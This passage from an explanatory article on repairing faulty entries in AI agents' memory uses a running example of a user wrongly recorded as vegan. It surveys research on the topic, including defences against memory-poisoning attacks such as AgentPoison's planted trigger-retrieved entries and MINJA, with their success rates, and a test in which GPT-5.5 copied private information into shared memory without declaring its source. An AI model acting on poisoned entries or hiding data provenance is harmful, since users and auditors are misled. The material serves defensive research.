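| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

An append-only memory keeps every entry in use. After the change, it did worse than no memory because the agent kept following outdated advice. "Last write wins", in which a new value replaces the old one, also did worse than no memory in the tool tests, where it stored only successes. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool never succeeds with the new one, so it never writes the value that would replace the old entry. When the benchmark stated the new facts directly, last write wins did exactly as well as TEPA. These failures are therefore a reason to avoid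 learning only from successes, but not a reason to avoid replacing an entry when a user states a new fact.

TEPA files each entry under a key that names its subject, such as "Ines's diet", and counts how often later evidence under the same key has supported it (*s*) or contradicted it (*f*). Its estimate that the entry still holds is

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The software archives the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the key's recent success rate falls below 34% after at least three recent outcomes. The agent does not retrieve archived entries, but an auditor can read them, and the software can restore them if the evidence changes again. When Zhou and colleagues removed this archiving step, the score in the simulated tool test fell from 0.950 to 0.211.

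By the formula alone, an entry with one supporting observation is removed after four contradictions, and an entry with ten is removed after 25. The rule about recent outcomes is meant to remove entries sooner. Under either rule, a single observation is not enough, which suits a tool that sometimes fails by chance. This caution would have helped on 3 March, because TEPA by default also requires three supporting observations before it proposes a new entry, and turn 14 was only one. On 24 March the same caution would work against Ines, because the assistant would wait for two more complaints even though she is a reliable source on what she eats.

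The design of the tests accounts for part of TEPA's advantage. In the tool tests, a fixed program acted on the entries, whereas a language model might have noticed that the advice no longer worked. The results were much closer in a third test, also run by fixed programs, in which user preferences changed. A version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them scored 0.872 after the preferences reversed, compared with 0.837 for no memory and 0.138 for append-only. Over the whole run, the difference between this version and no memory was within the margin of error.

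The method also needs a clear key for every entry. On benchmark questions that required several linked facts, TEPA answered 4% correctly. Ines's diet and her restaurants would probably have different keys, so evidence against E2 would not count against E3.

### Letting the agent rewrite its notes

Another way to automate corrections is to ask the agent to keep its notes up to date, as Anthropic does with its memory tool for developers. Claude can view, create, edit, insert into, delete and rename its memory files, and has a standard instruction to keep them "up-to-date, coherent and organized". None of these commands restores an earlier version, so a developer who wants to undo an edit has to save the versions separately.

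Zhang and colleagues tested which part of repeated rewriting causes the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles under different rules for updating its notes and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the model could do to its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
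| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No notes: keep the raw records | 76.6% |

The model did better when it could delete entries than when it could only add them, and did worst when it could edit them. Removing a bad entry therefore seems safer than asking a model to improve it. Hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones helped even more, which suggests that errors in existing notes affect how the model reads new material. The model can avoid that influence by rewriting a faulty entry from its source turn alone.

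The decline also occurs with more capable models. In a further test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes. With GPT-5.5, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it reached without memory. Optimising the prompt recovered only part of the loss, and did so by telling the model to distrust the memory.

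A short fact such as "Ines eats fish but no meat" contains less to distort than these lessons do, but E3 shows that consolidation can overstate even a short fact. When the agents in the puzzle tests could choose, they mostly kept the raw records and summarised little, and they did better than when they were forced to summarise at every step.

### Weakening suspect entries

Deletion and quarantine both force a yes-or-no decision, which is awkward when nobody is sure which entries are bad. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a gradual alternative for memories that an attacker has poisoned. They modelled their system, DREAM, on research into how people forget unwanted memories. It gives each entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the usual similarity score by it:

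score = *w* · cos(*v*<sub>*q*</sub>, *v*),

where *v*<sub>*q*</sub> is the embedding of the request and *v* that of the entry. An entry with a low weight stays in the store but seldom reaches the model.

DREAM adjusts the weights between tasks, in repeated rounds:

1. **Disturb.** The software adds a little random noise to every embedding.
2. **Measure.** It scores how well each entry withstands the noise. The score adds up the similarity between the disturbed and original embeddings, the entry's advantage over the average of all embeddings, and a second function of the same similarity. An entry whose score lies far enough below the mean becomes a suspect.
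3. **Adjust.** Entries that are stable and have proved useful regain weight. The weight of all others shrinks by the factor exp(−*λ*), with *λ* = *λ*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *ks*)(1 − *c*), where *s* is the degree of suspicion and *c* the usefulness so far, both from 0 to 1.

With *λ*<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the best settings in one of the tests, an entry with *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0 keeps only 9% of its weight after one round. Even an entry that nobody suspects, but that has not yet proved useful, falls to 67% of its weight after one round and 14% after five. A rule that matters once a year, such as Du's warning about the production database, could fade this way.

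Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with several defences, including a language model that audits the memory. They tested the defences against AgentPoison, which plants entries that a hidden trigger phrase retrieves, and MINJA, which Tan and colleagues also used. The agents answered questions about two sets of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini.

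| Attack and task | No defence | Model as auditor | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100.0% | 37.6% | 0.0% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 72.7% | 1.6% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 0.0% | 12.0% |

DREAM did better than the auditor in five of the six settings and worse in one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it did better in all six. DREAM also took 17% less time and used 27% fewer tokens than the auditor, answering ten requests in 178 seconds with about 46,000 tokens. The gap was smaller in a test with several cooperating agents, where DREAM completed 93.0% of tasks and the auditor completed 90.0%.

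The reason for these good results is less clear. Noise that is equally strong in every direction turns an embedding by an amount that depends, on average, only on the embedding's length. The two parts of the score that compare an entry with its noisy copy therefore don't measure the entry's meaning, although the paper presents one of them as a measure of semantic coherence. Only the comparison with the average embedding depends on where an entry lies among the others. That comparison may well catch planted texts that an attacker has tuned for the search. But "Ines is vegan" is an ordinary sentence about food, and the position of its embedding doesn't show that it is about the wrong person.

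Gradual weights also complicate an audit. If E2 had a weight of 0.4, it would reach the model for some requests but not others, and the auditor would need that day's weights to explain either outcome.

### Who may edit

The user, the operator and the agent can each correct an entry. Ines knows what she eats, but she can't see that E2 retired E1. The operator has the records but has to ask her about the facts. The agent can edit the entry at once, but it runs on the same model that made the error.

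When a user corrects an entry by telling the agent, the correction passes through the same steps that produced the error. In Chen and colleagues' tests, memory systems often failed at such updates. Ines would do better to edit the entry directly, or at least to check it after the agent says it has made the change.

The operator's access also raises a privacy problem, since an employer that could edit an assistant's memory could also read what employees had told it. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, owners of an organisation's account on a business plan can't view or edit a member's individual memories, although exports of the organisation's data include them. Owners can switch memory off, which immediately deletes every member's entries. The system does not log members' own edits, so a company investigating a wrong action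 can't learn from the audit log whether a member changed the entry beforehand. Administrators of Gemini Enterprise can also switch memory off for all users, and users can remove their own saved memories, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*.

Having users approve edits is a compromise between manual and automatic editing. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for programmers who work with coding agents. They first interviewed 12 developers, all of whom wanted to see and edit the memory the agent was using. Eleven rarely read their instruction files in full once the files grew, and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. Ten inspected the agent's code only when the result was wrong.

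In MemoSync the agent proposes each entry or change, and the developer approves, edits or rejects it. Every entry has a personal, project or session scope. When the developer moves to another project, the system suggests which entries to carry over and in what form. Before the agent writes code, the developer can see and change its selection of entries. While the agent works, they can see where it applies each entry and interrupt it, and afterwards they can check whether the code complies with the entries. These controls show where the agent has used an entry, which a list of stored entries doesn't show.

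In a test of this, 132 participants each built two web applications over two sessions apiece. One group used MemoSync, another an automatic memory, and a third a text file that participants maintained themselves. The MemoSync group performed significantly better on the tasks and, on average, had the most accurate idea of what the agent remembered. According to an exploratory analysis, this advantage on the tasks came mainly from better knowledge of the memory's contents, more than from the edits themselves. The MemoSync group checked and edited the memory much more than the other groups but did not report a higher workload.

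Nine developers then used the system on their own projects for a week and fitted the checks into their normal work. A week is too short to show whether people keep reading proposals once most of them are correct. Whether people approve a proposal also depends on how it is worded. Ines would have rejected "Ines is vegan" at once if she had seen it on 3 March, but she might well have approved "Choose only vegan restaurants", thinking it was a rule about her colleague's order.

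### What users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can correct

Most people don't run their own memory software, so their options depend on the controls a commercial product offers. The companies' own pages, dated between March and October 2026, describe the following ones.

| | What users can see | What they can change | What links a reply to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A partial summary, or a list of saved memories | Correct the summary; edit or delete saved memories | "Sources" under some replies |
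| Claude | A list of topics, each a short file | Edit or delete any topic | Citations when Claude refers to past chats |
| Gemini | Information that the user asked it to save | Edit or delete that information | "Previous chats" label under replies |

ChatGPT's memory is the hardest of the three to inspect, because much of it comes from a background process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that this process reads many past conversations and combines them into an up-to-date picture of the user. Users can review a summary of the result and add corrections. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out less relevant details and details from sources the product does not list individually. The memory may therefore contain errors even if the user finds none in the summary.

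Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026), in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, go further and say that users can neither inspect the profile nor take it elsewhere. That is too strong, because users can see and edit a summary, but the summary is the product's description of its memory, not the memory itself. MOSS never alters the original conversations and documents. It keeps its index in a separate database, so an error in the index can't damage the evidence needed to correct it.

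The background process also edits entries as time passes. OpenAI gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This keeps the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong city. But the date alone doesn't show that the trip happened, so if the user cancelled it without telling the assistant, the edit would record a trip that never took place.

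Some users prefer the older list of separate saved memories, which OpenAI still offers to some users, with a version history on some plans. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user calls the switch to a summary "really disruptive". They had used the list as a set of fixed settings, which a summary that changes by itself can't replace.

Until 2026, Claude's memory was a daily summary, which some business accounts still use. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the new form, a list of short files that Claude updates during the conversation. Users can read all the files, and a change applies to every later conversation. By default, Claude stores nothing about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and Anthropic counts a gluten allergy among these. A user can therefore delete a wrong entry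 about an allergy, but Claude might not save the correct one until the user turns on the setting that allows it. With the setting on, Claude displays a notice whenever it saves a sensitive entry, so the user can catch an error right away.

In Gemini, users can find, edit and delete what they have asked it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. When a reply draws on earlier conversations, they can press a button to regenerate it without personalisation. This is a simple form of the removal test, applied to all personal information at once. Ines could use it to learn that something stored about her caused her assistant's refusal, but not which entry was responsible.

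All three products can link a reply to earlier conversations, but the links are unreliable as evidence. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a reply, and Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says the label for previous chats sometimes appears by mistake. The links also start from a reply, whereas an auditor wants to start from a memory entry and find the turn it came from. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help page describes a link of that kind. If ChatGPT listed the conversation of 3 March as a source for its refusal, Ines could open it and recognise her colleague's order. If it listed only a saved memory, she could correct the memory but might never learn where it came from.

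Hiding an entry is also different from removing it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. In both ChatGPT and Claude, an entry can remain in memory after the conversation it came from is deleted. Deleting the conversation of 3 March would therefore keep "Ines is vegan" in memory and remove the evidence that it is wrong.

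### The right to rectification

In the European Union, Ines can use the law as well as the menus. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them "without undue delay". They can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Article 18 lets them require the organisation to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks their accuracy, which amounts to a quarantine.

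E2 is a simple case under these rules because it is a false factual claim about an identifiable person. The colleague has the same rights over E6 if the entry identifies them.

Inferred entries are harder to correct. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so data protection law can cover an opinion or assessment. It also held that accuracy depends on why an organisation collected the data. A candidate can't use Article 16 to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the wrong answers correctly show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, Ines could have E2 corrected but could not demand a change to the stored text of turn 14, which accurately records what she wrote.

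In 2018 guidelines on profiling, European data protection authorities state that the right to have personal data corrected covers the resulting profile as well as the data used to create it. They give the example of a patient whom a computer system places in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The classification may be statistically correct even if the patient never develops the disease, so the patient may only be able to add a statement.

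It is unclear how Article 16 applies to an agent's memory. "Ines probably prefers vegan restaurants" is a prediction, and one visit to a fish restaurant does not make it false. "Choose only vegan restaurants for Ines" is an instruction, so it cannot itself be inaccurate, although it rests on an inaccurate claim. A synthesised profile may have no separate entry to correct, and a company could amend the visible summary while the system goes on drawing the same conclusion from old conversations. Article 16 does not specify whether rectification then means changing the summary, the inference or the way the system makes it.

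## Repairing what was built on the wrong entry

After E2 is withdrawn and E1 restored, two entries in Ines's memory conflict. E1 records that she eats fish but no meat, while E3 still limits the agent to vegan restaurants. If she asks for the fish restaurant again, the agent may retrieve both and follow E3, because it reads like an instruction.

Two entries depend on E2. Consolidation derived E3 from E2 alone, so nothing supports E3 any longer. E5, "Ines's regular lunch place is Green Table", rests partly on E3 but also on Ines's remark that she likes the place. That remark doesn't depend on what the agent believed about her diet, so E5 should be kept. The auditor needs to know what each entry was based on, because deleting everything that depends on E2 would remove E5, and correcting only E2 would leave E3 in place.

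### Truth maintenance

Programs kept such reasons long before language models existed. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that runs beside a reasoning program and stores justifications for that program's beliefs. Each justification lists the beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system re-examines the beliefs that depend on it, and these go out too unless another of their justifications holds.

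| Entry | Justifications | After the withdrawal of E2 |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | {E2} | Out |
| E5 | {E3} or {Ines's remark} | In |

Whether E5 stays depends on how its supports are grouped. If they formed the single justification {E3, Ines's remark}, E5 would need both and would go out with E3. An ordinary provenance record lists only the parent entries, so it doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough. For E5, the auditor can decide this by reading the remark.

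Doyle's system also did not allow beliefs to support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent kept sending Ines to Green Table because of the vegan rule, and a later consolidation reinforced the rule because she ate there so often. The rule and the habit would then seem to confirm each other, although neither had any other support.

In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer stored each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let *a* be the assumption that turn 14 describes Ines's own diet, and *b* the assumption that she meant her remark about Green Table. E3 has the label {*a*}, and E5 has the two labels {*a*} and {*b*}. If the auditor gives up *a*, E3 has no label left, while E5 keeps {*b*}. The auditor can compare the memory with and without *a* before deciding anything, for instance while waiting for Ines to reply. The drawback is that *n* assumptions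 can form up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets.

In both systems, a program derived its beliefs by explicit rules, so a justification recorded exactly what had produced a belief. An agent's software can often only estimate an entry's parents, so repair methods apply Doyle's principle to records that may be incomplete.

### Corrections that stop at the first entry

Most research on agent memory doesn't address this problem. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 involve retrieval and 127 involve updating, but only 66 involve forgetting and 27 involve rollback, which means undoing a change and its effects. They found that systems treat an update as a local edit and rarely re-examine the summaries or procedures derived from the old value. A corrected fact can therefore sit beside outdated versions of itself. Similarly, a system may delete the entry that the user sees but keep the summaries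 made from it.

These counts show what researchers work on. Ding and colleagues did not count how many systems fail to pass on a deletion. The 27 works on rollback cover three different tasks: restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished job, and reversing something outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, Zep/Graphiti and A-MEM, on records in which somebody had deleted or corrected a source, or a tool had changed. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries were still available to the agent, and more than 92% of its later actions used invalid information. *MEMOREPAIR* presents a competing system, and none of the six was designed to withdraw derived entries, but they are the systems that people use.

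Changing or removing the derived entry solves the problem, and the method matters less. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in which deleting only the original record left as much of its content in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the remaining material, deleting it, or replacing it with a marker all removed the content. The difficulty for Ines is that only one of the two derived entries should be removed.

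### Dependency-guided rollback

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* makes that distinction. It starts from a failed task, a log of what the agent did and a list of entries already known to be wrong, and it aims to repair both the answer and the memory. It has five steps:

1. The software draws an execution graph from the log. The nodes are the user's messages, the agent's steps and the memory entries, and each link runs from an item to something that used it.
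2. From each faulty entry, or from the step that produced it, the software follows the links and collects everything it can reach.
3. It checks which of these items also have support that doesn't depend on the fault.
4. It makes a plan. It deletes the faulty entries, quarantines certain unsupported derived entries, marks unsupported steps as invalid and selects those that matter for the final answer.
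5. It runs the selected steps again in their original order, using the repaired memory, and always generates a new final answer.

If *F* is the set of faulty entries and *r*(*m*) the starting point for entry *m*, the second step collects

*A*<sub>0</sub> = ⋃<sub>*m* ∈ *F*</sub> Reach(*r*(*m*)).

For E2, this set contains E3, E5 and the refusal of 24 March. The software ignores links that show only the order of events, because an event that followed the fault may be unrelated to it.

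In the third step, a claim or plan *v* keeps its place if at least one of its direct sources *p* lies outside the affected set:

*v* is supported if some *p* ∈ sources(*v*) has *p* ∉ *F* ∪ *A*<sub>0</sub>.

A user's message doesn't count as support for a claim or plan, because it usually only prompts the step. But it can support a derived entry, so E5 stays because of Ines's remark. Like Doyle's, the rule also prevents circular support, because one affected item can't support another.

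The check is deliberately lenient. It keeps a plan that sets a destination and a budget if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty entry. For the same reason, the software would keep all of E5, which calls Green Table Ines's regular lunch place. Ines said that she likes Green Table, which is not quite the same, and "regular" may come partly from the vegan rule. A human auditor could ask her about that word. The check also trusts any entry that nobody has diagnosed as faulty.

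The quarantine rule is narrower than the list above suggests. The software quarantines an unsupported derived entry only if it contains a number, identifier, date or status term that occurs in a faulty entry and in no correct one. "Vegan" hardly fits any of these categories, and even if it counted as a status term, it also occurs in the correct entry E6, about the colleague. Taken literally, the rule would leave E3, "Choose only vegan restaurants for Ines", active, so her auditor has to quarantine it by hand.

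The replay in the last step is necessary because the agent's tool results can contain the error too. In one test, an assistant compared the prices of a product at several shops. A planted entry gave the price at one shop as $88.67, so the assistant recommended another shop that charged $66.95. Deleting the entry did not supply the right price, so the software also had to rerun the comparison, which showed that the first shop charged $63.99 and was the cheapest.

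### Whether the repair lasts

The researchers tested the method on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel booking and customer support. The faulty entries were planted, outdated, about another user, or distorted by a summary. In the main comparison, a judge model read a short record of each failure and wrote its own repair plan, which the same software carried out. All methods used GPT-4o.

Recurrence is the return of a repaired failure when the repaired memory is used again. To measure it, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. They tested only cases where the first repair had produced a correct answer.

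| Method | Answers corrected | Recurrence | Correct entries kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.03 |
| Delete the entries that affected steps used | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.05 |
| Repair by a judge model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.80 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.70 |
| Rollback with full replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.01 |

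Selective rollback corrected the most answers, 128 of 150 (calculated from the percentages), but 34 of them failed again the next day, leaving 94 lasting repairs. The judge model corrected 116, 14 of which failed again, leaving 102. Replaying every step left 117 lasting repairs but took about four times as many model calls as selective replay. For a memory that an agent will use for months, full replay therefore worked best, followed by the judge model and then selective rollback.

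That order depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, rollback and the judge corrected almost the same number of answers, and recurrence was 9.1% for rollback and 10.8% for the judge. With Qwen3.6-27B, rollback corrected 66.0% of answers and the judge corrected 61.3%, while recurrence was 6.1% for rollback and 19.6% for the judge. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not repeat the full replay with these two models.

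With GPT-4o, outdated entries caused 25 of the 34 cases of recurrence. To create such a fault, the researchers kept an old entry in memory and removed the newer one that should have replaced it. Deleting the old entry then leaves a gap, and the next session has neither version of the fact unless the replay writes the newer one again. This probably explains the high rate, though the researchers did not test it. Ines's agent would have the same gap if the auditor had deleted E2 without restoring E1.

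None of this is strong evidence about entries like E3. The method examined 143 derived entries in the 150 cases, found support for 141 and quarantined none. The test mainly measured the deletion of known faults and the regeneration of what had produced them. The support check made little difference, since without it the method corrected slightly more answers (88.0%) and kept 98.6% of the correct entries.

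The method also received the faulty entries as input, whereas an auditor has to find them first. An adapted version of MemAudit had to identify suspicious entries itself, with some help from the answer key, and corrected only 32.0% of the answers. On 50 more cases adapted from an existing benchmark, most with several planted entries, rollback corrected 68.0% of the answers and the judge model corrected 26.0%.

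### Withdrawing everything first

Following links and checking support takes time, and an agent that keeps working meanwhile may act on the entries being checked. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed their system, MemoRepair, to withdraw all descendants of a wrong entry at once and then decide which to restore. For Ines, both E3 and E5 would be temporarily unavailable. In one experiment, skipping this withdrawal cut the repair time by about half, but the agent could use every affected entry until the repair was finished.

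MemoRepair rebuilds each entry according to its type. If a fixed program produced the entry, MemoRepair runs that program again. If the entry is a summary or procedure, a model rewrites it, provided that enough valid material remains. If it is a skill trained into a model's weights, MemoRepair adjusts the weights. Entries that can't be rebuilt remain unavailable to the agent. The agent can use a rebuilt entry only if it passes a set of tests and the rebuilt entries it depends on are also restored.

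Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth. MemoRepair gives each candidate *i* a value *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and a cost *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, and calculates its net gain as

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub> − *λc*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *λ* sets how much cost matters. It then looks for the selection with the highest total gain in which every chosen entry comes with its prerequisites.

Suppose Ines's assistant had also derived a shortlist of lunch places from E3. Rebuilding the shortlist would bring a net gain of 5, but the system can't do so without a new dietary rule, which has no value of its own and brings a net loss of 3. Rebuilding both gains 5 − 3 = 2, so it is worthwhile. If the rule brought a net loss of 6, rebuilding both would lose 1, and the system should leave both out.

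MemoRepair finds the best selection by modeling the problem as a network of pipes between a source and a sink. A pipe of capacity 5 runs from the source to the shortlist, one of unlimited capacity runs from the shortlist to the rule, and one of capacity 3 runs from the rule to the sink. A minimum cut is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. The system rebuilds whatever remains connected to the source after the cut.

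| Cost of the rule | Cheapest pipe to cut | Still connected to the source | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rule to sink, capacity 3 | Shortlist and rule | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 6 | Source to shortlist, capacity 5 | Neither | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The unlimited pipe prevents any selection that keeps the shortlist but drops the rule. In general, the best total gain equals the sum of all positive gains minus the capacity of the minimum cut. This method is hardly necessary for two entries, but each further entry doubles the number of possible selections, and standard algorithms find a minimum cut quickly even in large networks. The result is only as reliable as the gains and losses that someone has to set beforehand.

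Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a collection of records of agents using software tools, and on MemoryArena, which contains long tasks that need memory. After corrections on ToolBench, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the entries it could try to rebuild. Attempting all of them restored 48.8%, but MemoRepair needed only 57% as much work. A simpler rule, which picked the entries with the most value for the work required, restored 41.2% with 62% of the work. On MemoryArena, MemoRepair restored 33.1% after corrections but only 5.1% after deletions, where attempting every entry restored at most 5.5%. Withdrawing entries first is therefore safe but loses a lot of information, since most of the withdrawn entries were never restored.

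The published task scores don't show whether agents did their work better afterwards. Zhao and colleagues calculated these scores from the entries each task used. They deducted one point for each entry with no valid replacement and half a point for each outdated version still in use, then divided the total deduction by the number of affected entries. Both deductions can apply to the same entry. Withdrawal therefore scores better by definition, because an outdated entry with no replacement loses a point and a half if it stays in use but only one point if the system withdraws it.

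### Links that nobody recorded

In these tests, MemoRepair left no affected entry in use, but that follows from its design as long as the record of links is complete. Zhao and colleagues then removed links at random.

| Links removed | Affected entries still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The damage is many times larger than the loss of links because one missing link hides everything beyond it. If software has a 99% chance of recording each link, a ten-link chain is complete with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90, so about one in ten has a gap. The measured rates are close to what chains of about 19 links would produce, since 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup> ≈ 17%. Real memories branch, and an entry with two recorded routes back to the fault is harder to miss. Long chains of summaries made from summaries are clearly the most exposed, whereas only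 one link separates E2 from E3.

Extra links cause the opposite error. If the record wrongly listed E4 as a parent of E5, a later mistake in E4 would make E5 suspect too.

Some links are missing because the agent leaves them out. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Their system blocks such a summary when the agent declares the source. One of the most capable models they used, GPT-5.5, copied the text without declaring the source, and all nine memory systems in the comparison failed every case of this kind.

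Links also show only which entries went into a derived entry, not which new ones should be added. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in entries that a model computes from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. When the memory tracked only the records the model had cited, it missed new records that belonged in the calculation. Tracking every change in the calendar or mailbox caught these but also marked more than 99% of the unchanged entries for rebuilding.

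### Rebuilding a derived entry correctly

An agent that notices an entry is no longer valid still has to work out the correct replacement. Xu and colleagues measured the two steps separately, using invented people with twelve months of messages, appointments and tasks. In one example, a contact is "important" if the person has had at least a certain number of one-off meetings with them in a recent period. The researchers then changed or deleted a record, or changed the definition.

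Let *m* be the share of changes that the memory misses, *r* the share of rebuilt entries that are right, and *a* the share of the remaining entries that are right anyway. The share of correct answers about changed entries is then

(1 − *m*) · *r* + *m* · *a*.

After definitions changed, a memory system that detected none of the changes had correct values for 7.5% of the affected entries. Another system detected nearly every change and had a model rebuild the entries, but only 6.7% were correct because the model miscalculated the new values.

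The four open models in the test, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each rebuilt at most 25% of these entries correctly, while exact computation from the records got at least 91% right. When a model wrote a small program for each definition and the software ran it on the records, most of the difference disappeared. A Claude model that could see all the relevant records also came close to exact computation. These entries require counting over many records, which is much harder than replacing a dietary rule. An entry such as "Ines's regular lunch place" may be similarly hard to rebuild if the agent defines "regular" by the number of visits.

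An alternative to repair is to keep no derived entries at all. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared the two using intensive-care records. An agent had to list a patient's medication after the hospital's system withdrew a document as misfiled. At the time of the revision, rebuilding only the affected entries used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding the whole memory. But when the tokens used to write the memory initially and for each later use were included, the agent with local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as one that kept no memory and reread the current documents.

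Those records were only a few hundred tokens long. When Chu added other documents from the patients' charts, up to about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models had cut off some of the extraction. Reading only the relevant documents remained cheapest at every length. The tests used two small models and put the whole memory into the context window, so they don't show which method would be cheapest for a store with years of conversation.

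Chu also tested whether facts with independent support survive local repair. In some cases, the withdrawn document named a drug that a valid document also listed. After local repair, the agent still listed the drug for 18 of 20 patients with both models. Agents that read the documents from scratch listed it for 18 and 19, so the few losses probably came from how the models read the documents, not from the repair.

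In Ines's case, the auditor quarantines E3 and doesn't rebuild it, because E1 already records what she eats. A new rule made from E1 would add another sentence that could be wrong. E5 stays active, and the auditor replaces E3 in E5's list of parents with the turn that contains Ines's remark.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The agent may also have used the wrong entry to take actions outside its memory. MemTX, a system by Li and colleagues, includes such actions in the repair. When it withdraws an entry, it follows the recorded links to everything that came from that entry and handles each item according to its type.

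| Type of descendant | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it so that the agent can rebuild it from valid sources |
| Reversible action | Records that someone must compensate for it |
| Irreversible action | Records it as a "leaked" effect |

MemTX doesn't check whether a belief has independent support. If the store classes E5 as a belief, the system revokes it together with E3, and the agent has to learn about Green Table again. In Li and colleagues' own tests, agents completed exactly as many tasks when the system revoked all descendants the same way as when it handled them by type. Removing the whole chain of repairs, by contrast, lowered task success by about 11 percentage points. The benefit of handling descendants by type is the record of actions that someone still has to deal with.

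MemTX also blocks irreversible steps, such as refunds or emails, while any new entries are awaiting approval. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of the nine systems that never caused an irreversible action based on a wrong value with any of the five models. The others did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases. Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere. The block would not have stopped a booking based on E2, because it tests whether an entry has passed the system's checks, and a user's message ranks among the most trusted sources.

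Replaying the agent's steps can itself do damage. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state may phrase its requests slightly differently, so that an outside service treats them as new and could, for example, process a payment twice. Software can avoid this by saving the result of every irreversible action and reusing it during the replay instead of contacting the service again. Dependency-guided rollback likewise restricts replay to tools that can be reset, tools that can be called again without further effect, and tools whose effects can be offset by a later action.

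MemTX gives each tool a fixed label for whether its actions are reversible, but that can change with time. Suppose that on 20 March the agent had followed E3 and booked a vegan restaurant for the 27th, with a deposit refundable until three days before the meal. On 24 March the auditor can still cancel and recover the deposit, but a day later the auditor can only cancel the booking. Ines might want to keep the table, so the agent should ask her before cancelling.

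## Checking that the correction holds

The auditor has restored E1, which records that Ines eats fish but no meat, withdrawn E2, and quarantined E3, the rule to choose only vegan restaurants. The agent may still make mistakes after its entries are corrected, so the auditor has to test it as well as read the entries. In the rollback tests with GPT-4o, about a quarter of the corrected answers failed again when a fresh agent used the repaired memory.

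### Five tests after a repair

| Test | Example for Ines | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the request that failed | "Book the fish restaurant for Thursday." | Books it |
| 2. Ask in other words | "Where can I get good seafood?" "Would the steakhouse suit me?" | Suggests fish restaurants, and points out that she eats no meat |
| 3. Presuppose the old belief | "Book a vegan place as usual." | Does not accept that she is vegan |
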